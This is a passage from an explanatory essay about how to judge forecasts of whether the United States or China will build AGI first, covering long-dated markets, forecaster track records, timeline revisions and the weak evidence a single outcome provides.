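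Finally, the wait may be very long. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075, so some of its forecasters may never learn their score. In real-money markets, a long wait also distorts the price. If savings earn 5% a year, a trader who is certain of receiving a dollar in ten years should pay only about 61 cents for it today. The price would then suggest a 61% chance of an event the trader considers certain.

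### What a forecaster's record is worth here

Kokotajlo has a strong record of forecasting AI. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that his co-writers on *AI 2027* say has "aged remarkably well". This is a good reason to take him seriously on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust him on what the Chinese government will do, which depends on different knowledge.

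Even good forecasters change their dates a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, expected progress to take longer than the writers did. It says the writers moved towards its view during 2025 and back again in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate for when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That shift of more than a year is larger than the gap between the two countries, which is only some months.

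Forecasters' record on dates is weak evidence about either country's chances of being first, though it suggests how much time there is for the lead to change. If AI improves more slowly than expected in both countries, a forecaster can be years out on the date and still name the right country. A forecaster could also get the year right and the country wrong.

It also takes many predictions to judge how accurate a forecaster is. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of the year-ahead forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. The question of which country builds AGI first will have only one outcome, and one outcome is a weak test of a probability.

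Suppose one forecaster gives China a 5% chance of being first and the United States 95%, while another gives them 30% and 70%. Both expect the United States to be first, but that outcome would be only slight evidence that the first forecaster had judged China's chances better, because 95% is not much higher than 70%. If China is first, that would be much stronger evidence for the second forecaster, who gave that outcome six times the probability.

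Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by answering smaller questions every year, such as which country's companies will lead Epoch's index next December and by how many months. Their answers would test how well they judge the size of the lead and how quickly it changes, both of which the calculation requires.
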